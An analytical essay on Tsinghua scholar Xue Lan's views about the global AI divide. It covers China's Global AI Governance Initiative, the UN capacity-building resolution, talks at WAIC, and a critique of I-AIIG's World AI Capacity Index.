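# Xue Lan on the AI divide, the Global South and inclusive AI governance

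## Xue Lan and China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative

Xue Lan is a scholar of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He argues that global governance of artificial intelligence (AI) must address the gap in AI capability between rich and developing countries, that countries with less capability need help to build their own, and that every country should have a part in making the rules. In *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods*, Xue and Chen (2026) warn against governance dominated by "a handful of technologically powerful nations". Chen Ying is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The article ran in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

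Xue's field is science, technology and innovation policy. According to the World Economic Forum's *Xue Lan*, a short biography, he received a doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University in 1991 and is a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet. He heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, which works under the Ministry of Science and Technology. The Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Lan Xue* adds two posts related to development. He is a member of the UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration, which advises the UN on how governments run public services, and sits on the board of the Sustainable Development Solutions Network, through which universities and research institutes work on the UN's development goals. Xue is therefore close to Chinese policymaking, and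 his views overlap a good deal with the government's, though the two remain distinct.

### The terms of the argument

The AI divide is the gap between countries in their ability to build, use and govern AI. Internet access is part of it, and Xue and Chen cite UN figures showing that nearly 2.6 billion people had no connection at the end of 2024. But access alone is not enough. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, argues that a country needs networks, computing power, trained workers, industries that can adopt the technology, and regulators, all at the same time.

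A country can have plenty of AI users and still be on the wrong side of the AI divide. Its students may draft essays and its shopkeepers write advertisements with a chatbot that runs in a data centre abroad, while no local university has the chips to train a model or the specialists to adapt one to local languages. If the chatbot gives a farmer bad advice about pesticide, no office exists to investigate. This dependence is clearest in language. In a *People's Daily* interview with Xue that Pekingnology (2026) translated, the interviewer recalled an Ethiopian representative who found Chinese AI particularly useful because it supported Amharic. Whether Amharic speakers had a usable model depended on which languages a foreign developer chose to support.

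The Global South is a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. It has no official membership list, and China's place in it is awkward. In a discussion translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*, Xue says that "China and other developing countries" want the world to attend to the divide. In the July 2026 interview, he places China beside the United States at the technological forefront. China can therefore speak for developing countries as one of them and also supply them with AI.

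Capacity building means helping a country get the skills, computing power, data and institutions it needs to use and govern AI. Inclusive governance means rule-making in which developing countries take part and from which they benefit. A country can benefit without taking part, for instance by using a free foreign model whose rules it did not help make. Xue and Chen argue that developing countries need better skills in spotting risks, making policy, enforcing regulations and negotiating abroad before they can participate fully.

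### What China proposed in October 2023

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented it as a set of proposals on development, security and governance. Five days later China sent it to the UN Secretary-General. The full text, the ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has a preamble and eleven recommendations. Most of the recommendations concern safety, privacy, bias and misuse, and mainly the fourth and the last address the AI divide.

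Under the fourth recommendation, every country, large or small, should have the same right to "develop and use AI", whatever its "social system". "Social system" is diplomatic language for the form of government, so the right belongs to one-party states as much as to democracies. China also asks countries to share AI knowledge and to release AI technologies under open-source terms, which let others use and adapt them. Few countries, however, can exercise the right to develop AI. Xue said in the July 2026 interview that perhaps only China and the United States had the resources to build the largest models. He thinks the opportunity for other countries lies in applying those models across their own industries. In practice, then, the right to use AI is the part that matters for most of the Global South.

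In the same recommendation, China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI. It also opposes creating barriers and disrupting supply chains through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". In the Chinese original, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls both the obstruction and the supply disruption "malicious"; the English version omits the word. The ministry named no country, but the target appears to be the United States. In *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance*, the Oxford doctoral student Sihao Huang reads the Initiative partly as a way of fighting back against American restrictions on China's chip industry and its most advanced AI work.

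Developing countries would probably gain less than China if those barriers fell. Xue and Chen trace these countries' weakness to education, research, skilled staff and infrastructure, and ending chip controls would not directly fix any of these.

The second recommendation matters to any country that imports AI. Suppliers should respect the importing country's sovereignty and obey its laws, and in the Chinese version they should also accept its legal jurisdiction. This protects a country that has AI laws and people to enforce them, but it would do very little for one that uses chatbots and has no regulator.

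China called for developing countries to have more "representation and voice" in global AI governance, with equal rights, opportunities and rules for all. It also endorsed wide participation and decisions by consensus. If a body wrote AI rules by consensus, a small state could block rules favored by a large one. China did not specify which body should work this way, and it proposed no seats or voting arrangements.

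The sentence on assistance says "Efforts should be made" to help developing countries close the gap both in AI and in the capacity to govern it, but doesn't name a country that should make them. China also supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI. Supporting discussions is a small commitment, but the venue matters because, as Huang points out, developing countries have far more influence at the UN than in the G7 or the OECD. Those two groups consist mostly of rich economies, and much of the early work on AI rules took place in them.

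The Initiative contains nothing a finance ministry could act on. It includes no fund or sum of money, places no obligations on any country, sets no deadlines, and offers no way to measure whether the divide has narrowed. In November 2025 the Government of China submitted the text again, to a UN commission on science and technology, as *Contribution by China* (2025). Declarations of principle usually lack such specifics, so a fairer test is whether later documents added them.

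### The UN resolution and the Action Plan

On 1 July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI capacity building that China had introduced. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024) that the decision was unanimous and that the resolution had more than 140 co-sponsors. The United States had put forward its own resolution on safe and trustworthy AI systems in March, as JURIST noted in *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024).

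In the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), member states resolved to bridge AI divides "between and within countries" and listed possible forms of capacity building: policy exchanges, technical assistance, training, joint research laboratories, and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the technology's owner free to refuse. The Assembly also stressed the need for adequate public and private financing and encouraged countries to provide more of it, partly through voluntary schemes. The resolution is not binding. The closest it came to setting a deadline was asking the Secretary-General to report on developing countries' difficulties by the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025.

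The resolution leaves out the Initiative's complaints about exclusive groups and technological monopolies. It calls instead for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", wording Washington could hardly object to. The parts of the Initiative about helping developing countries entered the UN text without much trouble, but China's quarrel with the United States does not appear there in recognisable form.

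On 26 July 2025 China published a thirteen-point plan at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) finally gives the work of capacity building to "leading countries in AI", a group that plainly includes China. It encourages them to work with developing countries to build infrastructure, set up joint laboratories, run training programmes and assemble datasets. It also calls for helping the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". These proposals are more useful than anything in the 2023 text, but they are still only encouragements, with no amounts or dates.

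The plan also changed what China proposed for the UN. China called the UN the main channel and backed two new mechanisms there, an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. These were much more modest than the institution "to govern AI" that China had floated in 2023. In July 2026, governments set up a separate body that China had proposed, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. China also made some countable pledges of help that month.

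### How Xue is connected to the Initiative

Xue's clearest link to the initiative is the national expert committee, which published two documents on AI ethics before 2023. Technology Times reported that Xue, as the committee's director, presented the earlier one, the governance principles of June 2019.

The third of the committee's eight principles was already titled "Inclusivity and sharing" in DigiChina's English translation, *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019). In it, the committee wanted AI to narrow regional disparities, help disadvantaged groups adapt and erase the digital divide, and warned against data and platform monopolies. The principle does not mention developing countries. In Chinese domestic planning, the stock phrase "regional disparities" normally refers to gaps between parts of China. The seventh principle calls for international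 dialogue and a governance framework based on broad consensus, but does not mention poorer countries' voice in that framework.

The ethical norms of September 2021 are similar. In AGORA's translation, *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the committee wanted AI's benefits shared fairly "in the whole society" and help for vulnerable and underrepresented groups. It also encouraged exchanges across borders. CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), includes a note that the norms contain no penalties or means of enforcement. In an interview that Schwarzman College published, Xue described the norms as guidance for companies and government, and innovation and governance as the two wheels that move AI forward.

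Some of the committee's wording appears in the Initiative. The Chinese text from the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee (2019) uses four adjectives for good AI systems (auditable, supervisable, traceable, trustworthy), which appear in the same order in the Initiative. The Initiative also reproduces, character for character, a clause about keeping AI always under human control from the norms in China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021). All three documents endorse "agile governance", which means regulating early with light tools and revising often, because a complete and careful law would arrive after the technology had changed. In *Agile Governance*, the podcast host Kaiser Kuo introduced Xue as one of the concept's intellectual architects.

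Chinese officials routinely reuse approved phrases, so the matching words are evidence of continuity between the documents but very weak evidence of who wrote them. The matches also concern safety, control and the general shape of governance, so they do not support crediting Xue with the Initiative's stance on the Global South. The Initiative's lines about obstruction and exclusive groups more closely resemble earlier Chinese diplomatic statements. Huang finds a complaint about "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technology in a Foreign Ministry paper of November 2022, and one about "exclusive small clubs" in a speech by China's UN ambassador in July 2023.

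Xue does not claim to have written the Initiative either, and he and Chen attribute it to Xi. In the *People's Daily* discussion he speaks as a commentator, mostly about why the Initiative is hard to carry out. He says that countries disagree about which risks matter and where to draw red lines, and that technology develops faster than the rules. He also complains of a regime complex, a set of overlapping international bodies and rules with none in charge of the rest, which leaves governments in a "maze of rules". His documented role is as a prominent supporter and interpreter of the Initiative, whose committee had used some of the same language years before.

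### Cooperation or influence

Huang, writing soon after the launch, saw some room for cooperation. China had proposed testing AI systems by level of risk, keeping them under human control and acting jointly against terrorist misuse, all of which resembled British, American and European proposals. He advised democracies to work with China on shared security problems, much as they do on climate and nuclear weapons, without being naive about its motives.

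The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) coordinates voluntary standards in the United States. Its *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) describes the 2025 plan, which builds on the Initiative, as a reflection of China's "ambition to shape global AI governance" amid technological competition. ANSI has a stake in the matter, since Chinese and American bodies compete over technical standards, but some evidence from the Chinese side also points to this ambition. SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, reported that Gao Lin, an official of China's internet regulator, wanted the Initiative to serve as a guiding framework for developing standards. Gao was speaking to a Chinese standards committee within weeks of the launch, so the remark is better evidence of domestic intentions than of success abroad.

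Both readings can be right, since a government may sincerely want common tests for dangerous models and also want a large say in who designs those tests. Huang worried that if rich democracies offer developing states neither access to AI nor a place in the discussion, those states may end up with a voice only in forums where China has undue leverage.

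## Talks and reports of 2024 and 2025 at WAIC and other forums

On 24 March 2024, five months after China announced the Initiative, Xue spoke at the China Development Forum, a yearly meeting in Beijing of Chinese officials and foreign executives and scholars. He listed five obstacles to governing AI, which did not include the gap between rich and poor countries. By July, his account of the obstacles included it.

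### The five obstacles of March 2024

The first obstacle in the official summary by the China Development Research Foundation (2024) is that lawmaking is slower than AI development. A law has to go through rounds of argument and consultation, and AI developers keep working in the meantime.

The second is poor information. Officials don't know what risks a new system carries, and companies don't know which risks officials care about. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published a longer translation of the remarks, in which Xue compares ordinary regulation to a "cat and mouse" game. Companies try to evade the rules and the government tries to catch them, whereas with AI both sides may simply lack information.

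Third, misuse costs much less than prevention. Anyone can fake a video for almost nothing, while a platform that wants to catch fakes has to screen everything its users upload. According to the summary, Xue said that prevention costs far more than the harm it might avert. Taken literally, that would be an argument against prevention, so he presumably meant that prevention costs far more than carrying out the misuse.

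The fourth obstacle is the regime complex, a set of many overlapping bodies with no one in charge. Professional associations, international organisations, foundations and companies all have a stake in governing AI and some ability to do it. Xue pointed out that the Chinese government can regulate Chinese companies but not American ones, and that the UN may not be able to manage many companies at all. Software that reads X-rays, for example, could fall under health guidance from the World Health Organization, technical standards from the International Telecommunication Union, ethical principles from UNESCO and the law of each country that buys it. If these conflict, no one has the authority to resolve the conflict.

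The last obstacle Xue named was geopolitics, meaning the rivalry between China and the United States. The US government described its technology export controls as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict limits on a few sensitive technologies, but Xue asked what really counted as a small yard.

He offered five remedies: joint research on safety, agile governance, self-regulation by companies, stronger global governance, and cooperation between China and the United States. The summary does not address poorer countries in particular. The first three obstacles mainly affect governments with AI companies to regulate, which most governments do not have.

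Xue mentioned a "digital divide" on 1 April, at an academic conference on China's digital economy. He said AI would change which jobs exist, which could shift the distribution of income and so worsen the divide and social injustice. He seems to have meant inequality within a society. The international gap that worried him in that speech was China's gap with the United States. China had more than 130 large language models, but many were foreign open-source models in a Chinese "shell", and American export bans had cut off its access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips.

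### The gap enters the list at WAIC 2024

On 4 July 2024, I-AIIG held a forum at WAIC on governing the most advanced AI. The Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily (2024) listed four difficulties for international governance in its account of Xue's presentation: institutions change out of step with technology, the technology gap between developed and developing countries is hard to close, the regime complex is complicated, and consensus is still at an early stage. The list no longer included the problems of information and cost, or geopolitics as a separate item.

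The newspaper did not put this list in quotation marks, and the phrases about pace and the technology gap appear word for word in a draft report that Xue described at the forum. The list is therefore good evidence of what he presented but weaker evidence of his own wording. SHINE's *Forum highlights challenges and solutions for global AI governance* (2024) quotes him directly, in English, but on the familiar theme that AI moves faster than regulation and "no single regulatory body can manage AI alone".

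The gap makes most of the March obstacles worse, although there is no record of Xue drawing these links at WAIC. A small country might have three officials for all of its digital policy. They can save some time by copying rules that other countries have tried, but they still have to work out whether those rules fit. If they want to know how a chatbot was trained, they have no developer within their jurisdiction to summon. A criminal anywhere in the world can clone a voice for a few dollars, but trained investigators and detection software take a much larger share of a poor country's budget than of a rich one's.

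The regime complex is especially hard on poor countries. Each forum needs a delegation that understands the subject, so a rich state can attend ten while a poor one has to choose among them. Geopolitics also leaves poor countries exposed, because those that make neither chips nor models can lose access to them if Washington or Beijing restricts exports.

Zeng Yi, an AI ethicist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used the term "regime complex" quite differently at the conference. He recommended building one in which government, industry, researchers, the media and the public would each accept duties. He and Xue don't necessarily disagree, since Zeng wanted more kinds of people to take responsibility and Xue complained that nobody coordinates them. Zeng also criticised rich countries for promoting their technology to developing ones without seeming to care what those countries needed.

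I-AIIG's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024) reports that another speaker, Alexander Kriebitz of the Technical University of Munich, directly discussed the capacity gap between North and South. He argued that, besides infrastructure and applications, people needed education that would let them trust AI.

### AI and the 169 development targets

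Xue also spoke at the WAIC plenary that day. In the remarks printed by the Xinmin Evening News (2024), he said that progress on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a set of 17 goals for 2030 with 169 more specific targets, was disappointing. He said a recent analysis had found that AI could help with 134 of the targets and would have adverse effects on "a small part". The newspaper's headline was about joining hands to bridge the digital divide, but the printed remarks do not discuss the divide.

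The number 134 almost certainly comes from *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* by Vinuesa and colleagues (2020), who asked experts to reach a consensus on how AI might affect each target. The experts judged that AI could help achieve 134 targets but might also inhibit 59, or 35 percent of all the targets, which is hard to call a small part.

The two figures add up to 193, but there are only 169 targets, so at least 24 must appear in both. AI might help and hinder the same target in different ways. Crop advice by phone, for instance, could raise harvests for farmers who have phones while leaving those without them further behind. Subtracting 59 from 134 therefore doesn't give a net benefit. The totals also don't measure how large each effect would be.

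In the study's 2019 preprint, which had slightly lower counts of 128 and 58, the researchers warned that AI might increase "inequalities among and within countries", a possible harm that is central to Xue's argument. *An assessment of requirements in investments, new technologies, and infrastructures*, a later review, breaks down the possible harms by type of target. AI might inhibit 38 percent of the social targets, 33 percent of the economic targets and 30 percent of the environmental ones.

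The study was also four years old when Xue cited it, and it predates ChatGPT. A later study, *The global diffusion of artificial intelligence exposes an efficiency–transformation gap*, compares the spread of AI with countries' scores on seven of the goals, including health, education and climate. Measured scores improve on expert judgement, but reducing inequality is not among the seven goals, so the scores provide little evidence on whether AI widens the gap between countries.

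Vinuesa and colleagues support Xue's claim that AI could help with most of the targets, but not the claim that the harms are few. Xue would have made a stronger case for helping poorer countries if he had also quoted the 59 targets that AI could hinder, because a technology that helped nearly everywhere and did little harm would need much less governing.

After mentioning the UN resolution on capacity building, Xue called on countries to work together to break down "all kinds of barriers". The newspaper does not explain which barriers he meant.

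### The plan written with Alibaba

*Global AI Governance and China's Plan* (Gu, Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2024), the draft report from the WAIC forum, is more specific. It calls for removing barriers between countries, institutions and academic disciplines, letting AI talent, capital and technology move freely, and giving companies fair access to foreign markets. I-AIIG and Alibaba issued the draft jointly for public comment. Two of its four named authors work for I-AIIG and two for Alibaba, which sells cloud computing and AI models. Xue told the WAIC audience that he and his team had compiled it, but he is not among the named authors or reviewers, so its wording is better attributed to the two organisations than to him.

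The draft gives four reasons why the gap may grow, citing research from the International Monetary Fund and other bodies. Investment in AI tends to go to rich economies that have already automated. AI also erodes the advantage of low production costs that many poor countries have used to attract factories. If a robot can sew a shirt cheaply in Germany, a clothing company has less reason to open a plant in Bangladesh. AI also adds much more to a rich economy than to a poor one, and countries with weak industries have little influence over the rules. The cited IMF article is a forecast from 2020, before the chatbot boom.

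The document reflects China's awkward place in the Global South. Gu and colleagues group China with Europe and "the broad range of developing countries" still following the United States in core AI capabilities, but a few pages later they call it one of the front-runners in the global AI race.

Some of the draft's proposals are useful. Gu and colleagues want countries to build shared platforms for computing power, data, open-source software and safety testing, together with open datasets in many languages. A university that can't afford its own chips could then rent time on a common system. They also call for developing countries to have more representation and aid, largely repeating the Initiative's wording. But they don't say who would pay for the platforms or decide who gets to use them.

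They rely heavily on the market to close the gap. They say market rules should play the basic role in distributing computing power, data and algorithms around the world, and the interplay of computing, models and applications should become a "natural force" that narrows the divide. In the long run, they argue, the market will have to solve shortages of computing power and data. But their first explanation for the widening gap is that investors prefer economies that have already automated, which is also a market effect. They don't explain why the market would start to narrow the gap instead.

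Alibaba has an obvious interest in this part of the argument. Gu and colleagues credit big cloud companies, including Alibaba, with repeatedly cutting the price of AI services, and conclude that these cuts point to a way of sharing computing power fairly. A separate box promotes Alibaba's models and reports that one of them beats an OpenAI model in Chinese. Gu and colleagues also warn against regulating too early, a position that would suit any company selling AI.

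Lower prices do help a clinic or a small business that only wants to use AI, but they do much less for a country that wants its own engineers, data centres and regulators. Alibaba's best example is SeaLLMs, a family of models it built for languages such as Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian, which English-centred developers had served badly. But those languages have tens of millions of speakers or more, and a company has far less reason to build a model for a language with two hundred thousand.

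### The World Peace Forum and WAIC in July 2025

Speakers at the World Peace Forum discussed inclusion in early July 2025. Xinhua (2025) reported that Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI development strategy, wanted all countries to have a say and saw geopolitical tension as the greatest risk to cooperation. Xiao Qian, a colleague of Xue's who had reviewed the 2024 draft, said that even the smallest consensus was extremely hard to reach. The article does not mention Xue.

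No record of Xue's remarks at the World Peace Forum between 2023 and 2026 turned up. He spoke at its special video conference in June 2020 about the pandemic, AI ethics and cooperation between China and the United States, according to *World Peace Forum Special Video Conference Holds Sub-Forum* (2020), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which organises the forum.

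At WAIC on 27 July 2025, the day after China published its Action Plan, Xue presented a new I-AIIG report, *From Consensus to Action: Building an Inclusive and Equitable Global AI Governance Framework*. I-AIIG's *Forum on "Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) summarises it. The institute saw a shift from theory towards action, but said that applying human-centred principles still suffered from "fragile consensus, weak enforcement, and uneven execution".

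These weaknesses apply to China's own proposals as much as to anyone else's. The non-binding UN resolution of 2024 probably won wide support partly because it committed countries to little. Uneven execution is the weakness most closely tied to the AI divide. Stronger enforcement would not fix it, because a country can't comply with a rule it lacks the staff to carry out.

The report's priorities were agile governance, "security zones for cooperation among major countries" and more inclusive international networks. The summary does not define the zones, but they are probably areas of shared danger in which China and the United States could work together despite their rivalry. That might well make AI safer for everyone, but it would leave important decisions to the two countries that already have the most power over it. The summary does not explain how smaller countries would take part in the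 zones or who would fund the networks.

Nicole Wong, an aide to Malaysia's deputy prime minister, called the lack of inclusiveness a key gap in AI governance. She pointed to deepfakes and AI scams, which cross borders easily while regulation differs between countries. The forum met at Alibaba's Shanghai site, continuing the company's connection with this work.

### Melbourne, November 2025

The International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum opened at the University of Melbourne on 27 November 2025 with the theme "Inclusive AI: Who Builds, Who Benefits?". Tsinghua hosted it with the University of Melbourne, the National University of Singapore and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Xue chaired the plenary session, but neither I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2025) nor Tsinghua University's report on the event includes any remarks by him.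 The theme is therefore evidence of his institute's priorities, not of a new argument from Xue.

Nearly a hundred experts attended from China, Australia, Singapore, the United States, Britain and New Zealand, all rich countries except China. Representatives of the UN and of companies such as Microsoft and Google also came, but I-AIIG's account lists no experts from Africa, Latin America, South Asia or the Pacific islands. This is a serious omission for a meeting about who builds AI and who benefits from it. In I-AIIG's account, the plenary speakers mostly discussed opaque models, China's domestic AI plan and the difficulty of regulating companies.

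The theme got more attention elsewhere on the programme. Roundtable participants worried about unequal digital access and "intelligence divides", and speakers called for stronger regulators and wider participation in governance. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, told the opening ceremony that inclusive AI "will not emerge automatically". His view is hard to reconcile with that of Gu and colleagues, who a year earlier had expected the market to supply a "natural force".

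I-AIIG also issued a report that month called *Advancing Inclusive Global AI Development through Jointly Built and Shared AI Infrastructure* (2025), whose title takes up the 2024 draft's idea of shared platforms. Another report, datelined Melbourne, was *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* (2025).

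## What countries lack: the World AI Capacity Index of 2026

On 18 July 2026, Xue presented I-AIIG's World AI Capacity Index at WAIC as a consultation draft. *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), I-AIIG's account of the launch, defines AI capacity as a country's ability to turn computing resources, data, talent and institutions into "sustained economic and societal value".

By this definition, owning the resources is not enough. A government that buys ten thousand chips and leaves them idle has very little AI capacity, while one that rents a modest model and runs a good crop-warning service on it has more than its hardware would suggest. This seems a sensible way to think about poor countries, but capacity in this sense is hard to measure. Someone has to separate the income that comes from AI from the effects of good schools and reliable electricity, which help a country get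 more out of almost any technology.

The index has six dimensions: knowledge creation, technology diffusion, value generation, strategic governance, regulatory capacity and adaptive learning. Judging by the names, the first three cover development and the last three cover governance. "Adaptive learning" probably refers to the agile governance that Xue has promoted for years.

Using data from 92 countries, I-AIIG found large disparities in AI capability. In many countries, AI was developing faster than its governance. Regulatory institutions and participation in international standards were also uneven across countries. The institute recommended more compatible rules, closer cooperation and more sharing of capacity.

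These findings are unsurprising. The details would be more useful, but I-AIIG's account gives no indicators, weights or country scores, and no public copy of the draft turned up. That is awkward for a consultation draft, because outsiders can't object to weights they haven't seen. Without the method, readers also can't check the finding that development outpaces governance. To compare the two, I-AIIG had to decide what level of regulation matches a given level of research, and a different choice could change the result.

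I-AIIG's *2026 WAIC From Consensus to Action* (2026), the notice for the launch event, lists Huawei as co-organiser. Huawei sells AI chips and cloud services, so it would gain if governments decided they lacked computing power. There is no evidence that Huawei was involved in producing the index.

### One total for two kinds of weakness

Most existing indexes measure either how much AI a country develops and uses or how well it governs AI, according to Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025). A few, such as Stanford University's AI Index Report, cover both. I-AIIG combines both in one "unified assessment model".

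The advantage is that a country can't look strong merely by adopting AI quickly. If its banks use AI to refuse loans and no office can hear complaints, its score should fall. A government that cares about its ranking then has a reason to pay for regulators as well as chips.

The drawback is that strength in one area can hide weakness in another. The two countries below and their scores, each out of 100, are invented.

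| Dimension | Country A (invented) | Country B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge creation | 70 | 20 |
| Technology diffusion | 80 | 35 |
| Value generation | 75 | 30 |
| Strategic governance | 30 | 75 |
| Regulatory capacity | 20 | 70 |
| Adaptive learning | 25 | 70 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

Country A has active AI companies and almost nobody to supervise them. Country B has a good law and competent officials, but few engineers and little for the officials to regulate. A donor who saw only their average scores might send both the same package, even though A needs inspectors and B needs computing power and training.

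A different formula would help only partly. The geometric mean, which multiplies the six scores and takes the sixth root, is lower when the scores are uneven. A country that scored 50 on everything would stay at 50, while A would get about 43 and B about 44, so A and B would still look nearly identical. Publishing all six scores would be better, and I-AIIG may well intend to do so.

The World Innovation, Technology and Services Alliance (WITSA), an industry body, did something similar in *No Economy Is Strong Across All Seven Pillars of AI Development*, which gives each of 105 economies seven separate scores and a combined one but deliberately omits an overall ranking. WITSA does publish its method, the source of each of its 83 indicators, and every value it estimated because data were missing. I-AIIG could copy this practice even if it kept its own six dimensions.

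### The countries outside the sample

The UN has 193 member states, so a sample of 92 countries leaves out at least 101. I-AIIG does not name the 92 in its account, but an index needs comparable statistics, and the countries without them are often very small, very poor or at war. If those are the ones left out, the true gap between countries is probably wider than the index shows.

Pacific island states are likely candidates. Karim (2026) reports in *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* that Tonga is adopting AI tools to help people deal with the government in their own language. Kiribati has used AI to monitor its fisheries, which helped it recover about $2 million in fines for illegal fishing. Neither country had to train a frontier model to do this. An index that counted research papers and start-ups would miss most of the benefit, even if it included both countries.

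Whether the divide is growing also depends on what is counted and where. Xue wrote in an article of 8 October 2026 that the gap was still widening, with computing power, data, models and talent concentrated in a few countries and companies. In July, a Chinese government research institute had reported that developing countries in its 46-country index were on average catching up in the number of large models and of high-level AI degree programmes (Liu Yin, 2026, *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*). The institute gave some of the credit to the UN resolution on capacity building and to China's own assistance plan, but the narrowing alone doesn't show that either contributed. The index also probably leaves out most of the poorest countries, because it covers only 46.

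### Where the computing power is

When Xue opened the discussion at the July forum, he cited the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The UN General Assembly created the panel in 2025. Its 40 experts come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. The report came out on 1 July, less than three weeks before the index.

The UN panel's diagnosis largely agrees with I-AIIG's. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026), the panel's experts warned that countries would not share AI's benefits fairly unless governments invested in infrastructure, people, governance and international cooperation.

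UN India's *AI explained* (2026), a guide to the panel's work, calls for investment that lets countries govern and deploy AI "on their own terms", whereas I-AIIG's definition emphasises value. A country could get plenty of value from AI while a foreign company controlled the model, the data centre and the price. The regulatory dimension may capture some of this. When it announced the report, the United Nations also cautioned that governments rely on evidence that does not necessarily reflect local conditions, a fair warning for anyone using a global index.

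Two countries, almost certainly the United States and China, hold roughly 90 percent of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns...* (2026). Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) reports that only 32 countries host data centres specialised for AI, and that Africa and Latin America together have 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. China News Service's *中国为世界拿出了一张AI机遇清单* (2026) cites a World Bank finding that low-income countries have under 0.1 percent of total data-centre capacity.

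Simple counts of data centres can mislead. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, gives two totals for the United States from different sources, over 5,400 and 4,438. The source with the lower total lists about 500 each for Germany and Britain, around 369 for China and about 260 for all of Africa. That count puts China behind Germany, which makes no sense as a ranking of AI power. A huge cluster for training models counts the same as a small hall of web servers. Capacity is the better measure, and Africa's position looks worse on it.

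Only 32 countries have specialised data centres, so at least 60 of the 92 in I-AIIG's sample have none. Their scores depend heavily on whether the index counts computing power rented from abroad, which I-AIIG does not explain in its account. If it doesn't count rented power, most of the sample has little to convert into value. If it does, a country could score well while depending on a supplier that can cut it off.

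### Engines, roads and drivers

In the July interview with the *People's Daily*, Xue responds to this concentration by dividing AI development into two halves. The first is building frontier models, in which perhaps only China and the United States can compete. The second is applying those models across industries. In Pekingnology's *Let's Talk It Through* (2026), he says that every country has possible uses for AI and that applying it offers "tremendous opportunities for innovation".

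The evidence supports his view of the frontier. In the 46-country index that Liu described, the United States scored 78.44 and China 60.49. The third-placed country was 20.5 points behind China, a bigger gap than the one between China and the United States. Cai and Guan cite Stanford figures showing that the United States and China produced most of the significant AI models of 2025, while the other countries listed produced fewer than ten in total.

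There are also good examples of innovation in applications. One that Brookings describes is InkubaLM, a small South African language model for Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiXhosa and Zulu. Its developers focused on a few language tasks and kept it small enough to run largely on local devices rather than in a distant data centre. Still, poorer countries also lag in AI use. Brookings cites a Microsoft estimate that about 25 percent of working-age people in rich countries used AI tools in late 2025, compared with 14 percent in the Global South.

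Xue may have given part of the reason in a speech published on 30 July. In *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, Xue (2026) compares today's language models to the engines of early cars. For a decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype, cars were a novelty for the rich. They entered ordinary life when Ford cut prices and governments built suitable roads. Long journeys then needed petrol stations, and families who couldn't pay in cash needed loans and insurance. Accidents led to driving licences, traffic lights and traffic laws.

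Xue thinks AI needs a similar system around it, including electricity and networks, rules on data and liability, and organisations willing to change how they work. He mentions reports from several years ago that AI could read medical images more accurately than doctors, but says hospitals still had to settle who would be responsible for a fatal mistake. Officials in California told him that driverless lorries were technically ready for the motorway, but that adoption would probably be slow because drivers' unions opposed them.

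The speech is mainly about China, and it ends with China's ambition to stop being a "technology follower". Applying its argument to developing countries is an inference, though a natural one. Most countries with many cars never had a major car manufacturer. They imported the vehicles, built the roads and tested the drivers. By analogy, a country could do well without a frontier model of its own if it had power, internet connections, regulators and trained people.

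Many countries don't have those things. Cai and Guan report that 93 percent of people in high-income countries use the internet, but only about 27 percent in low-income ones do. Xue is right that every country has uses for AI, but that doesn't mean every country can innovate with it.

Xue also said in the speech that technology, institutions, organisations and culture depend on one another, and that lacking any one would make lasting competitiveness difficult. If so, the index should not be a plain average, because a country could then make up for missing regulators by publishing more research.

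### Dependence and open-weight models

In Xue's history of the car, many countries had to import oil once cars became widespread, and a geopolitical order formed around oil. He did not extend this warning to AI, but countries that only apply foreign AI might end up in a similar position.

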